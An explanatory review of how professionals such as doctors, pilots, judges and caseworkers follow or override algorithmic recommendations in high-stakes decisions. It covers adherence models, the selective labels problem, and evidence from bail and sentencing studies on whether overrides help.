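# AI recommendations to a human who keeps final responsibility: modelling the gap between recommended and chosen actions in high-stakes decisions

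## What is the gap between a recommended and a chosen action?

In hospitals, courts, child-protection agencies and cockpits, software analyses a case and recommends an action, and a person then decides what to do and is responsible for the result. Researchers in operations management, computer science and statistics call this arrangement "expert-in-the-loop" or "AI-advised decision making", among other names. The person, here called the decision-maker, often does something other than what the software recommended. Yet *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) points out that most methods for computing recommendations assume people will carry them out perfectly. This raises the questions of how often people depart from advice, whether they are right to, and what a designer should recommend if she expects people not to follow some of the advice.

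### One prescription

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and, if those don't work, with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. More than 40% of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient.

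Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care doctors individually in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. For each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly rates of fluid and vasopressor, saw on a screen doses presented as an AI system's recommendations, then prescribed again. The researchers had written these doses themselves, without an AI system, and had deliberately made some of them dangerous.

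Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of these doctors first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, reads a recommendation of 200, and settles on 150. The recommended action is 200, the chosen action is 150, and the action she would have taken without the recommendation is 100. The outcome is what happens to the patient, and this study had none because the patient was a mannequin. A real hospital's records would include the chosen action and the outcome, and perhaps the recommendation, but almost never what the doctor would have done without it.

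Measuring influence requires the doctor's first dose, here 100. Festor and colleagues divided the change in the doctor's dose by the distance between her first dose and the advice, so 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it fully. The invented doctor scores (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. Doctors changed their prescription after seeing the screen in 105 of 228 trials (46%). The study had no trials in which doctors reconsidered without advice, so some of those changes may have been second thoughts that any pause would have produced.

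A comparison group avoids that problem. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors written patient cases on a computer, some with an AI dose and some with no advice. Doctors who saw the AI dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by 90 ml an hour on average, relative to doctors who treated the same patients unaided. This design shows what a typical doctor prescribes unaided, but not what each doctor who saw the AI dose would have prescribed without it.

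### Why a prescription is unlike a film

Viewers ignore most of what a streaming service recommends, and its engineers can accept that. They judge such systems largely by clicks and viewing time, as *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) observes, and a viewer who dislikes a film can switch it off. The paper classes a streaming choice as a low-stakes or easily reversible decision, where people can tolerate errors. It classes medical treatment as a decision that demands human oversight even when the goal is fairly clear and the result fairly easy to check.

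Responsibility also changes the setting. A viewer who chooses badly spoils only her own evening and owes nobody an explanation, but doctors and judges make decisions about other people's bodies and liberty. They hold what *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) calls "the ultimate responsibility of making decisions". A recommendation gives them information about the case, but a complainant or a court may also use it against them later, depending on the legal duties in force. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as a penalty that the decision-maker incurs whenever she deviates from the recommendation, and gives the example of a judge reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail.

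People see the outcome only of the action they took. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the arrestee would have come back to court without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treat it as the main obstacle to evaluating decisions made with algorithmic advice. A film service faces a milder version, since it never learns how much a viewer would have enjoyed a film she skipped, but it can easily offer her the film again, whereas a court cannot hold the same hearing twice. So a long record of overridden recommendations does not by itself show which overrides were mistakes.

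### Agreement and adherence

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The decision-maker's baseline policy is the one she follows without the system's advice. Agreement means she chooses the recommended action, for whatever reason, and an override means she chooses any other action. The adherence level θ is the probability that she acts on the recommendation instead of her baseline policy.

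The effective policy is the resulting mixture of recommended and habitual actions. If θ is 0.7, and the system recommends 200 ml for a certain kind of patient while the doctor habitually gives 100 ml, about 70% of these patients get 200 ml and 30% get 100 ml.

People often depart from advice because they have private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for goods that fold or compress. Workers holding the goods could tell which ones did, and they packed some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended.

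It is easy to confuse agreement with adherence. Take two doctors (again invented) who each handle 100 cases with the same software.

| Out of 100 cases | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided choice already equals the recommendation | 95 | 40 |
| Unaided choice differs from the recommendation | 5 | 60 |
| … and she switches to the recommendation | 0 | 30 |
| … and she keeps her own choice | 5 | 30 |
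| Agreement | 95% | 70% |
| Share of differing cases in which she follows the advice | 0% | 50% |

Agreement between a doctor's final choice and an AI's recommendation doesn't show that she relied on the AI, because she might have made the same choice without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final choice matches the recommendation, given that the person's own prior judgment differed from it. A hospital that logs only agreement will conclude that Doctor A relies heavily on the software, even though it changed none of her decisions. Doctor B agrees with the software far less often, but she follows it in half the cases where its recommendation differs from her own judgment.

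The two quantities have a simple relation. Let c be the share of cases in which the unaided choice already matches the recommendation. If the decision-maker follows the advice with the same probability θ everywhere, then

agreement = c + (1 − c) × θ.

For Doctor B that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, an instrument that scores the risks of releasing an arrestee before trial. They computed its recommendation in every case. Her decisions matched it in 69.9% of the cases where she didn't see it and 75.5% of those where she did. Putting both figures into the formula gives a θ of about 0.19, so the advice changed her decision in roughly one in five of the cases where it could have, much less influence than the 75.5% alone suggests. The estimate is rough because the 5.6-point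 difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, so θ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.32, and because the formula assumes that the advice never pushes a judge the opposite way.

Even a very high adoption rate is hard to interpret when researchers have not recorded what people would have chosen unaided. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at three hospitals in China in which an AI system proposed daily insulin doses and physicians reviewed them on their morning rounds. The physicians adopted 752 of 760 proposals, or 98.9%. The report describes this as high adherence, but it doesn't give the doses the same physicians would have chosen unaided for those patients, so it establishes only agreement. The physicians may have deferred to the system, or it may have proposed roughly what they would have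 prescribed anyway, which is plausible because it had matched senior physicians' performance on retrospective data. Recording this baseline need not be hard. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose a dose unaided, again after seeing the AI's dose, and again after seeing its explanation.

Agreement is harder to define for doses, because two people rarely pick exactly the same number and researchers have to decide how close is close enough. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* required the same direction and a difference of at most 20%. A looser tolerance would have raised its agreement figures without any change in behaviour.

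The mixture of "follow" and "ignore" is a simplification. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a decision-maker by the decision she makes without a recommendation and whether she adopts a recommendation when she gets one. This is possible because the paper assumes that people never respond by moving against the advice. The description does not fit the doctor who went from 100 to 150 after reading 200, since 150 is neither her baseline nor the recommendation. A fuller description, called the response distribution, would give the probability of every possible action for each recommendation and situation. It is more accurate but takes far more data to estimate.

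None of these terms indicates who was right. Doctor A's five overrides could all have been correct or all mistaken. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both.

### Scores, recommendations and automation

The Public Safety Assessment also shows that advice can take the form of scores or a recommended action. The instrument uses the arrestee's age and nine factors about prior criminal history to compute three risk scores, for failing to appear in court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature.

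A judge who receives only the scores has a forecast and must weigh the harms herself. Two judges can accept the same forecast of a 20% risk and properly decide differently because they weigh a missed hearing against a night in jail differently, so it makes little sense to say that either has overridden a score. Once the formula has turned the score into a recommendation, someone has already weighed the harms, and a judge who disagrees may be rejecting the forecast or the weights. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* makes a similar distinction between systems that forecast a patient's fluid needs and systems that learn a sequence of treatment decisions.

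Full automation removes the gap. A closed-loop insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump itself, so the recommended and delivered doses are the same and θ equals 1 by construction. The label "AI-assisted" can hide the difference between automation and advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, applies it to both closed-loop control and decision support. A good result for a pump is weak evidence of how well the same algorithm would work as advice to a physician who may decline it.

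### Decisions that follow one another

The sepsis doctor has to prescribe again an hour later, when the patient's condition has changed, partly because of the treatment she gave. The standard mathematical model for repeated choices of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP).

At each step the process is in some state, such as the patient's blood pressure, blood results and treatment so far. The decision-maker takes an action, such as a pair of doses, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This is called the "Markov" property, and it means that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction of the next state. It holds only if the designer includes everything relevant in the state, and in medicine it holds only approximately.

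Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay; with λ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of all the discounted rewards under that policy:

R(π) = E[ r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + λ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold if somebody follows π throughout. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest return. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy always assigns a single fixed action to each state, and computers can find it efficiently. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, learned its dosing policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It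 used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that estimate good policies from experience.

### Advice that is best only if people obey it

The formula for the return assumes that somebody carries out the policy at every step. If the doctor follows the advice only some of the time, the patient is treated according to the effective policy, so the return of the recommended policy describes a treatment the patient doesn't receive.

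Advice that would be best if always followed can do worse than no advice if the doctor sometimes ignores it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that standard care has a return of 10. A new treatment has a return of 12 if followed by the right dosing, and 0 if the doctor returns to her old dosing habits halfway through. If she always followed advice, the best recommendation would be the new treatment with the new dosing. Suppose instead that she follows each piece of advice with probability θ = 0.8. She stays with standard care with probability 0.2, and completes the new treatment correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8. The expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 12 = 9.68, which is less than the 10 she would get without advice. The new treatment is worth recommending only if θ exceeds 5/6. Below that, the designer does better to recommend standard care. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that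 in examples like this the loss relative to the baseline can be arbitrarily large, and they build the chance of being overruled into the MDP.

With a fixed θ, this failure needs at least two steps. In a single decision, the action that is best if followed is also the best one to recommend, because the baseline part of the mixture is the same whatever the system advises. That can change if the probability of being followed depends on the recommendation. Suppose a bold dose would bring a benefit of 10 but doctors accept it only 20% of the time, while a moderate dose would bring 6 and they accept it 80% of the time. With a baseline benefit of 0, recommending the bold dose yields 2 on average and the moderate one 4.8.

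Faros and colleagues divide the possible responses to this gap into two kinds. Designers can try to get the person to follow more of the advice, for example by making recommendations simpler, keeping them close to her current practice, or giving her some control over the system's output. Or they can accept that she will follow only part of the advice and change it. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* (2024), a summary of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's work, describes their model as adjusting the recommendations instead of the human behaviour. The two approaches can overlap. When Alibaba changed its recommended box sizes for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule the recommendation, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

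Raising adherence helps only where the advice is better than what the person would otherwise do using her private information. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, a doctor who followed every recommendation would also have given the dangerous doses. Adjusting the advice avoids pressing anyone to obey, but it requires estimates of θ and of the baseline policy, and few institutions record what their staff would have done without advice. Because θ is a single number, it also does not distinguish a doctor who overrides because she noticed something at the bedside from one who overrides out of habit.

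## How often do professionals depart from recommendations, and are they right to?

Professionals override fewer than one in five recommendations in some settings and nearly three in four in others. Judging whether they are right to do so is harder, because it depends on which recommendations they reject, and the result of the rejected option is usually unknown. The most careful evidence comes from American bail courts, where most judges who override an algorithm predict worse than it does and a few predict better.

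### Hospitals, cockpits, shops and child protection

Software in many hospitals and clinics checks each prescription as the doctor enters it and displays an alert if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug. Doctors override the alert when they prescribe the drug anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The study's reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

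That average hides a large difference between types of alert. Doctors overrode 77.4% of the allergy alerts and 78% of the kidney-function alerts, but the reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital with these figures should probably show fewer allergy alerts and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss, a conclusion it could not have reached from the override rates alone.

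Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that instructs the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, used radar data from the Boston area to see how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction, but more slowly or more gently, and 24% moved the opposite way. The override rate is 24% or 87%, depending on whether a late or gentle climb counts as following the advice. Some of the pilots who moved the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb. A pilot who looks out of the window has information that the system lacks, but she may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the system may have told the other crew to descend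 on the assumption that she will climb. Collisions are so rare that their absence from the radar data is almost no evidence that these pilots were right.

Retail is a lower-stakes setting where the results are easier to see. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants received recommendations from a data-driven tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the merchants overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Here too the average combines gains and losses, since overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on products in decline. This may be because the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants' own knowledge was worth more there. Forbidding all overrides would have made the company better off overall, but it would have lost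 the gains on growing products.

The best-known study in child protection, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), made use of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, and they see a risk score calculated from county records. For a time, the system displayed wrong scores for some reports. The study found that workers changed their decisions once the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could read the allegation and the family's records for themselves, so they could probably see that some of the scores made no sense.

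This is good evidence that people can override selectively, which the merchants and doctors managed only in part, but weaker evidence that the overrides were better for the children. The researchers could compare a displayed score with the correct one, but a correct score is still only a forecast, so a worker who departs from a wrong score has not necessarily made the best decision for the family. A malfunctioning system's errors are also easier to catch than a working system's, because a family's records may flatly contradict a miscalculated score.

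### Two judges with the same override rate

Bail judges decide whether an arrested person goes home before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 62 judges' decisions in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and prior arrests, converts the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges could override its recommendations for any reason.

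Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommended release much more often, harsh overrides were slightly more common, at roughly ten in every 100 cases compared with nine lenient ones. Some harsh overrides may have been accidental, since the researchers counted a defendant as detained if the judge set monetary bail and he didn't pay it.

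Judges elsewhere override far more often. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled the default attached to the risk score about two-thirds of the time (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). Recommendations still affected decisions there. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which Kentucky judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and in an earlier version of the paper Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

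Two different kinds of disagreement can produce the same override rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm recommends releasing 84 of 100 defendants. One judge accepts its ranking of who is riskiest but is stricter, and releases only the 70 with the lowest scores. Another judge also releases 84 people, but she detains 7 whom the algorithm would release and releases 7 whom it would detain. Each judge overrides 14 recommendations. The strict judge disagrees with the algorithm about how much risk is acceptable, which data on defendants' behaviour cannot settle. The second judge disagrees about which defendants are riskier, and her prediction can in principle be checked. She has improved on the algorithm if the 7 people she released against its recommendation behave better than the 7 she detained against it would have done.

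Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm, releasing the same share of defendants)

Here M is the share of released defendants who commit pretrial misconduct, either by failing to appear in court or by being arrested for a new crime. For the strict judge, ΔM is zero because the algorithm would have picked the same 70 people. For her colleague, ΔM is negative if the colleague's swaps lowered misconduct and positive if they raised it. The comparison makes sense for bail because bail law gives judges one objective, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low.

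### Outcomes that nobody sees

The second term of that formula runs into the selective labels problem because it covers defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. Estimating their behaviour from released defendants with the same low scores would be a mistake if the judges had good reasons for detaining the others.

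Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores, and 20 of them would commit misconduct if released. The judges notice something in ten of the files and detain those ten people, eight of whom would have committed misconduct. Of the 90 released, 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 13.3%. An analyst who works only from the records will attribute that rate to the algorithm, although releasing all 100 would have produced a rate of 20%. Because the judges detained riskier defendants, the algorithm looks better than it is and the judges look worse by comparison. If they had detained people who were safer than average, the algorithm would look worse than it is.

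We can't observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore calculated their results under two extreme assumptions, first that none of these defendants would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got a usable estimate only because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, which shows how such defendants behave when released.

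### What the judges' overrides achieved

By that method, an estimated 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of defendants at random. The standard error on that estimate is 14 points, so the true share could be below half, but even a third would be evidence against judges' use of discretion.

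Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%. That estimate is rough, and the true figure could be as high as 20%. If the estimate is close to right, the judges were jailing people who were no more dangerous than the ones they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 arrests instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit it.

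Different priorities don't seem to explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge who cared much more about violence than about missed hearings might accept a worse overall rate, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only failures to appear, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and finally with each offence weighted by its cost to society. The results barely changed, and with the cost weights 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so trading accuracy for racial fairness doesn't explain the errors of the others. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each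 group.

I would expect these checks to satisfy most readers that the judges predicted badly, given what the law asked of them.

All 62 judges saw the algorithm's recommendation, so the study compares judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone. It doesn't show whether the same judges would have done better or worse without it. The algorithm is also not especially sophisticated. When the researchers built a stronger one with machine learning, the share of judges who did worse than it rose to 95%.

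### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so their advantage was not luck. Estimates for single judges are too noisy to identify these judges exactly, so the researchers labelled a judge "low-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who probably don't beat the algorithm, but its misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. The low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above it.

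A court administrator could not tell high-skill judges from the others by monitoring override rates. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on the information the algorithm uses. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not detectably predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, although that estimate is uncertain with only 62 judges.

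High-skill and low-skill judges did differ in how they handled private information. To isolate this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The model applies the judges' habits more consistently than they do, but without anything they learned from the rest of the file. High-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else they were using helped. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs and would have made fewer errors by following their own habits mechanically.

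Some of the reasons appear in the written report that judges received on each defendant. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose file noted aggravating factors such as a threat to a victim, both of which predict misconduct. They also set monetary bail 9.9 percentage points more often, although the report contained nothing about what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

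The study also examined how judges responded after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate did not change.

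These findings describe the better judges more than they explain why those judges do better. When the researchers added the contents of the written reports to their model, the reports accounted for about 1 point of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point deficit and almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. The judges normally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they can't have learned much from meeting the defendant either. It is still largely unknown what the best judges notice, which makes it hard to teach.

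Studies of other professions show the same unevenness, as Angelova and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from medical guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't apply.

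### Whether more agreement would help

If most overrides are mistakes, judges who follow the advice more often should get better results. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, compared judges who often follow pretrial recommendations with judges who rarely do. The frequent followers released more than three times as many defendants, and their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller. Similarly, in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates. In both places, harsh overrides seem to be the more harmful ones, because they put people in jail and prevent very little reoffending or misconduct.

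Following recommendations more often does not necessarily improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

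### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing is harder to assess than bail, because the law lets a judge consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Virginia uses a risk worksheet for people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offences. Probation officers or prosecutors fill it in when the state's sentencing guidelines recommend incarceration, according to *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*. Offenders with low scores are then recommended for diversion to an alternative such as probation. In 2016, 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low-risk, according to *Judging Risk*. The median judge diverts only about 40% of those recommended for it, by Stevenson and Doleac's count, and so overrides about 60% of the recommendations.

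Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when the state adopted the instrument. Judges responded to it. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac report longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, although the legislature had wanted fewer low-risk people in prison. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

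Judges were more lenient than the instrument recommended towards defendants with certain personal circumstances, such as being married or having a job, and harsher towards Black defendants, according to the summary of the findings in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). They were also lenient towards young defendants, whom the instrument tends to score as high-risk. Even so, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the state adopted the instrument, according to The Washington Informer's account of the research.

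Whether the judges were right depends on the departure. Giving Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied is difficult to defend. Leniency towards a 20-year-old is easier to justify because, although youth predicts reoffending, many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who holds that view has good reason to depart from a score that treats youth only as a risk factor. A measure based only on reoffending would count both departures as errors.

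Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences, and reoffending would have risen slightly. The last result depends on assuming that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had some skill at identifying the more dangerous people among those with the same score, the actual increase would have been larger.

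Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions and reports that low-risk offenders received markedly less jail time, although racial bias persisted. This is compatible with the earlier study's findings, because shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores can cancel out in the total.

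### What the pooled evidence says

The largest synthesis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers many tasks besides high-stakes professional decisions. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within the groups. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* notes that the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. It also cites an earlier count by Hemmer and colleagues (2021), in which the person with AI help performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

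Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining a person with an AI tended to produce gains where the person alone outperformed the AI, and losses where the AI was better. Part of the explanation is that overriding well gets harder as the AI improves. On a yes-or-no question, an override improves the decision only if the advice was wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides at random will be wrong in nine out of ten overrides. Her overrides improve her overall accuracy only if more than half of the advice she rejects is wrong, even though only a tenth of all the advice is.

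In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review concludes that risk instruments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in which the instruments were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the one randomised field trial, in Dane County, found no significant change in judges' errors. The review also found no sign that judges defer too readily to the instruments. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a recidivism tool, criticises many researchers for assuming uncritical reliance without any empirical basis. These findings don't rule out over-reliance elsewhere, since many other workers have less discretion than judges and face more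 serious consequences for ignoring a score.

Most of this evidence concerns scores and simple instruments. Field data on professionals who receive advice from language models are only beginning to appear. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned of possible errors. They were free to ignore the warnings. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Because the tool mainly reviewed decisions that clinicians had already recorded, these results may not carry over to systems that recommend an action from the start.

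### Limiting overrides

An institution that knows most overrides are mistakes may want to restrict them. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a complete ban would improve the typical judge's decisions but would also stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm. Banning overrides only for low-skill judges would be better in theory, but the study's estimates are too imprecise to classify most individual judges reliably.

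Another option is to restrict discretion in particular cases instead of for particular people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan (2024) on a different set of pretrial data, which found that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. The estimate is a minimum and uses weaker assumptions about what judges want, so it doesn't conflict with the 90% above. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where those errors occurred gave better results than leaving everything to the judges. Whether replacing all of their decisions was also better depended on how one weighed jailing people against misconduct.

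A third option is to give each worker a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a sensible person would use them. In their model, a caseworker handles T cases one after another and may override the default recommendation in at most K of them. In each case she sees the gain, which is how much better the result would be if she overrode the default. Sometimes the gain is zero because the default is already right.

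She should override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. Write V(τ, k) for the best total result she can expect with τ cases to go and k overrides left. With τ cases left, counting the current one, the threshold is

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what she loses in the remaining cases by having one override fewer. With two cases and one override, this is simply the average gain she can expect from overriding in the last case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 0 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The average is 3. In the first case she should override if the gain is 10 and hold back if it is 2.

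So a worker on a budget will sometimes follow advice she knows to be worse. This will mislead an auditor who takes her agreement as approval and a designer who learns from her choices. Her threshold for overriding advice also falls as her remaining budget grows, so she can decide the same case differently depending on how much she has already used.

Pokharel and colleagues also prove that how often she overrides doesn't depend on how large the gains are overall. If every gain were ten times larger, saving an override would be worth ten times more, so she would override in exactly the same cases. The shape of the distribution does matter. She should save her overrides if a few rare cases bring enormous gains, but use them more readily early on if the gains are all fairly similar, because waiting is then worth little. In an example with two cases and one override, moving from a lighter to a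 heavier tail within one family of distributions cut the chance that she overrides in the first case from about 33% to 28%.

Pokharel and colleagues studied records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. No algorithm advised the caseworkers, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict their usual placements and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override. Overrides followed capacity to some degree: after a week in which more households than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. This would fit caseworkers using up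 a limited number of overrides early in the week, but it would also fit a backlog of difficult weekend cases, and Pokharel and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

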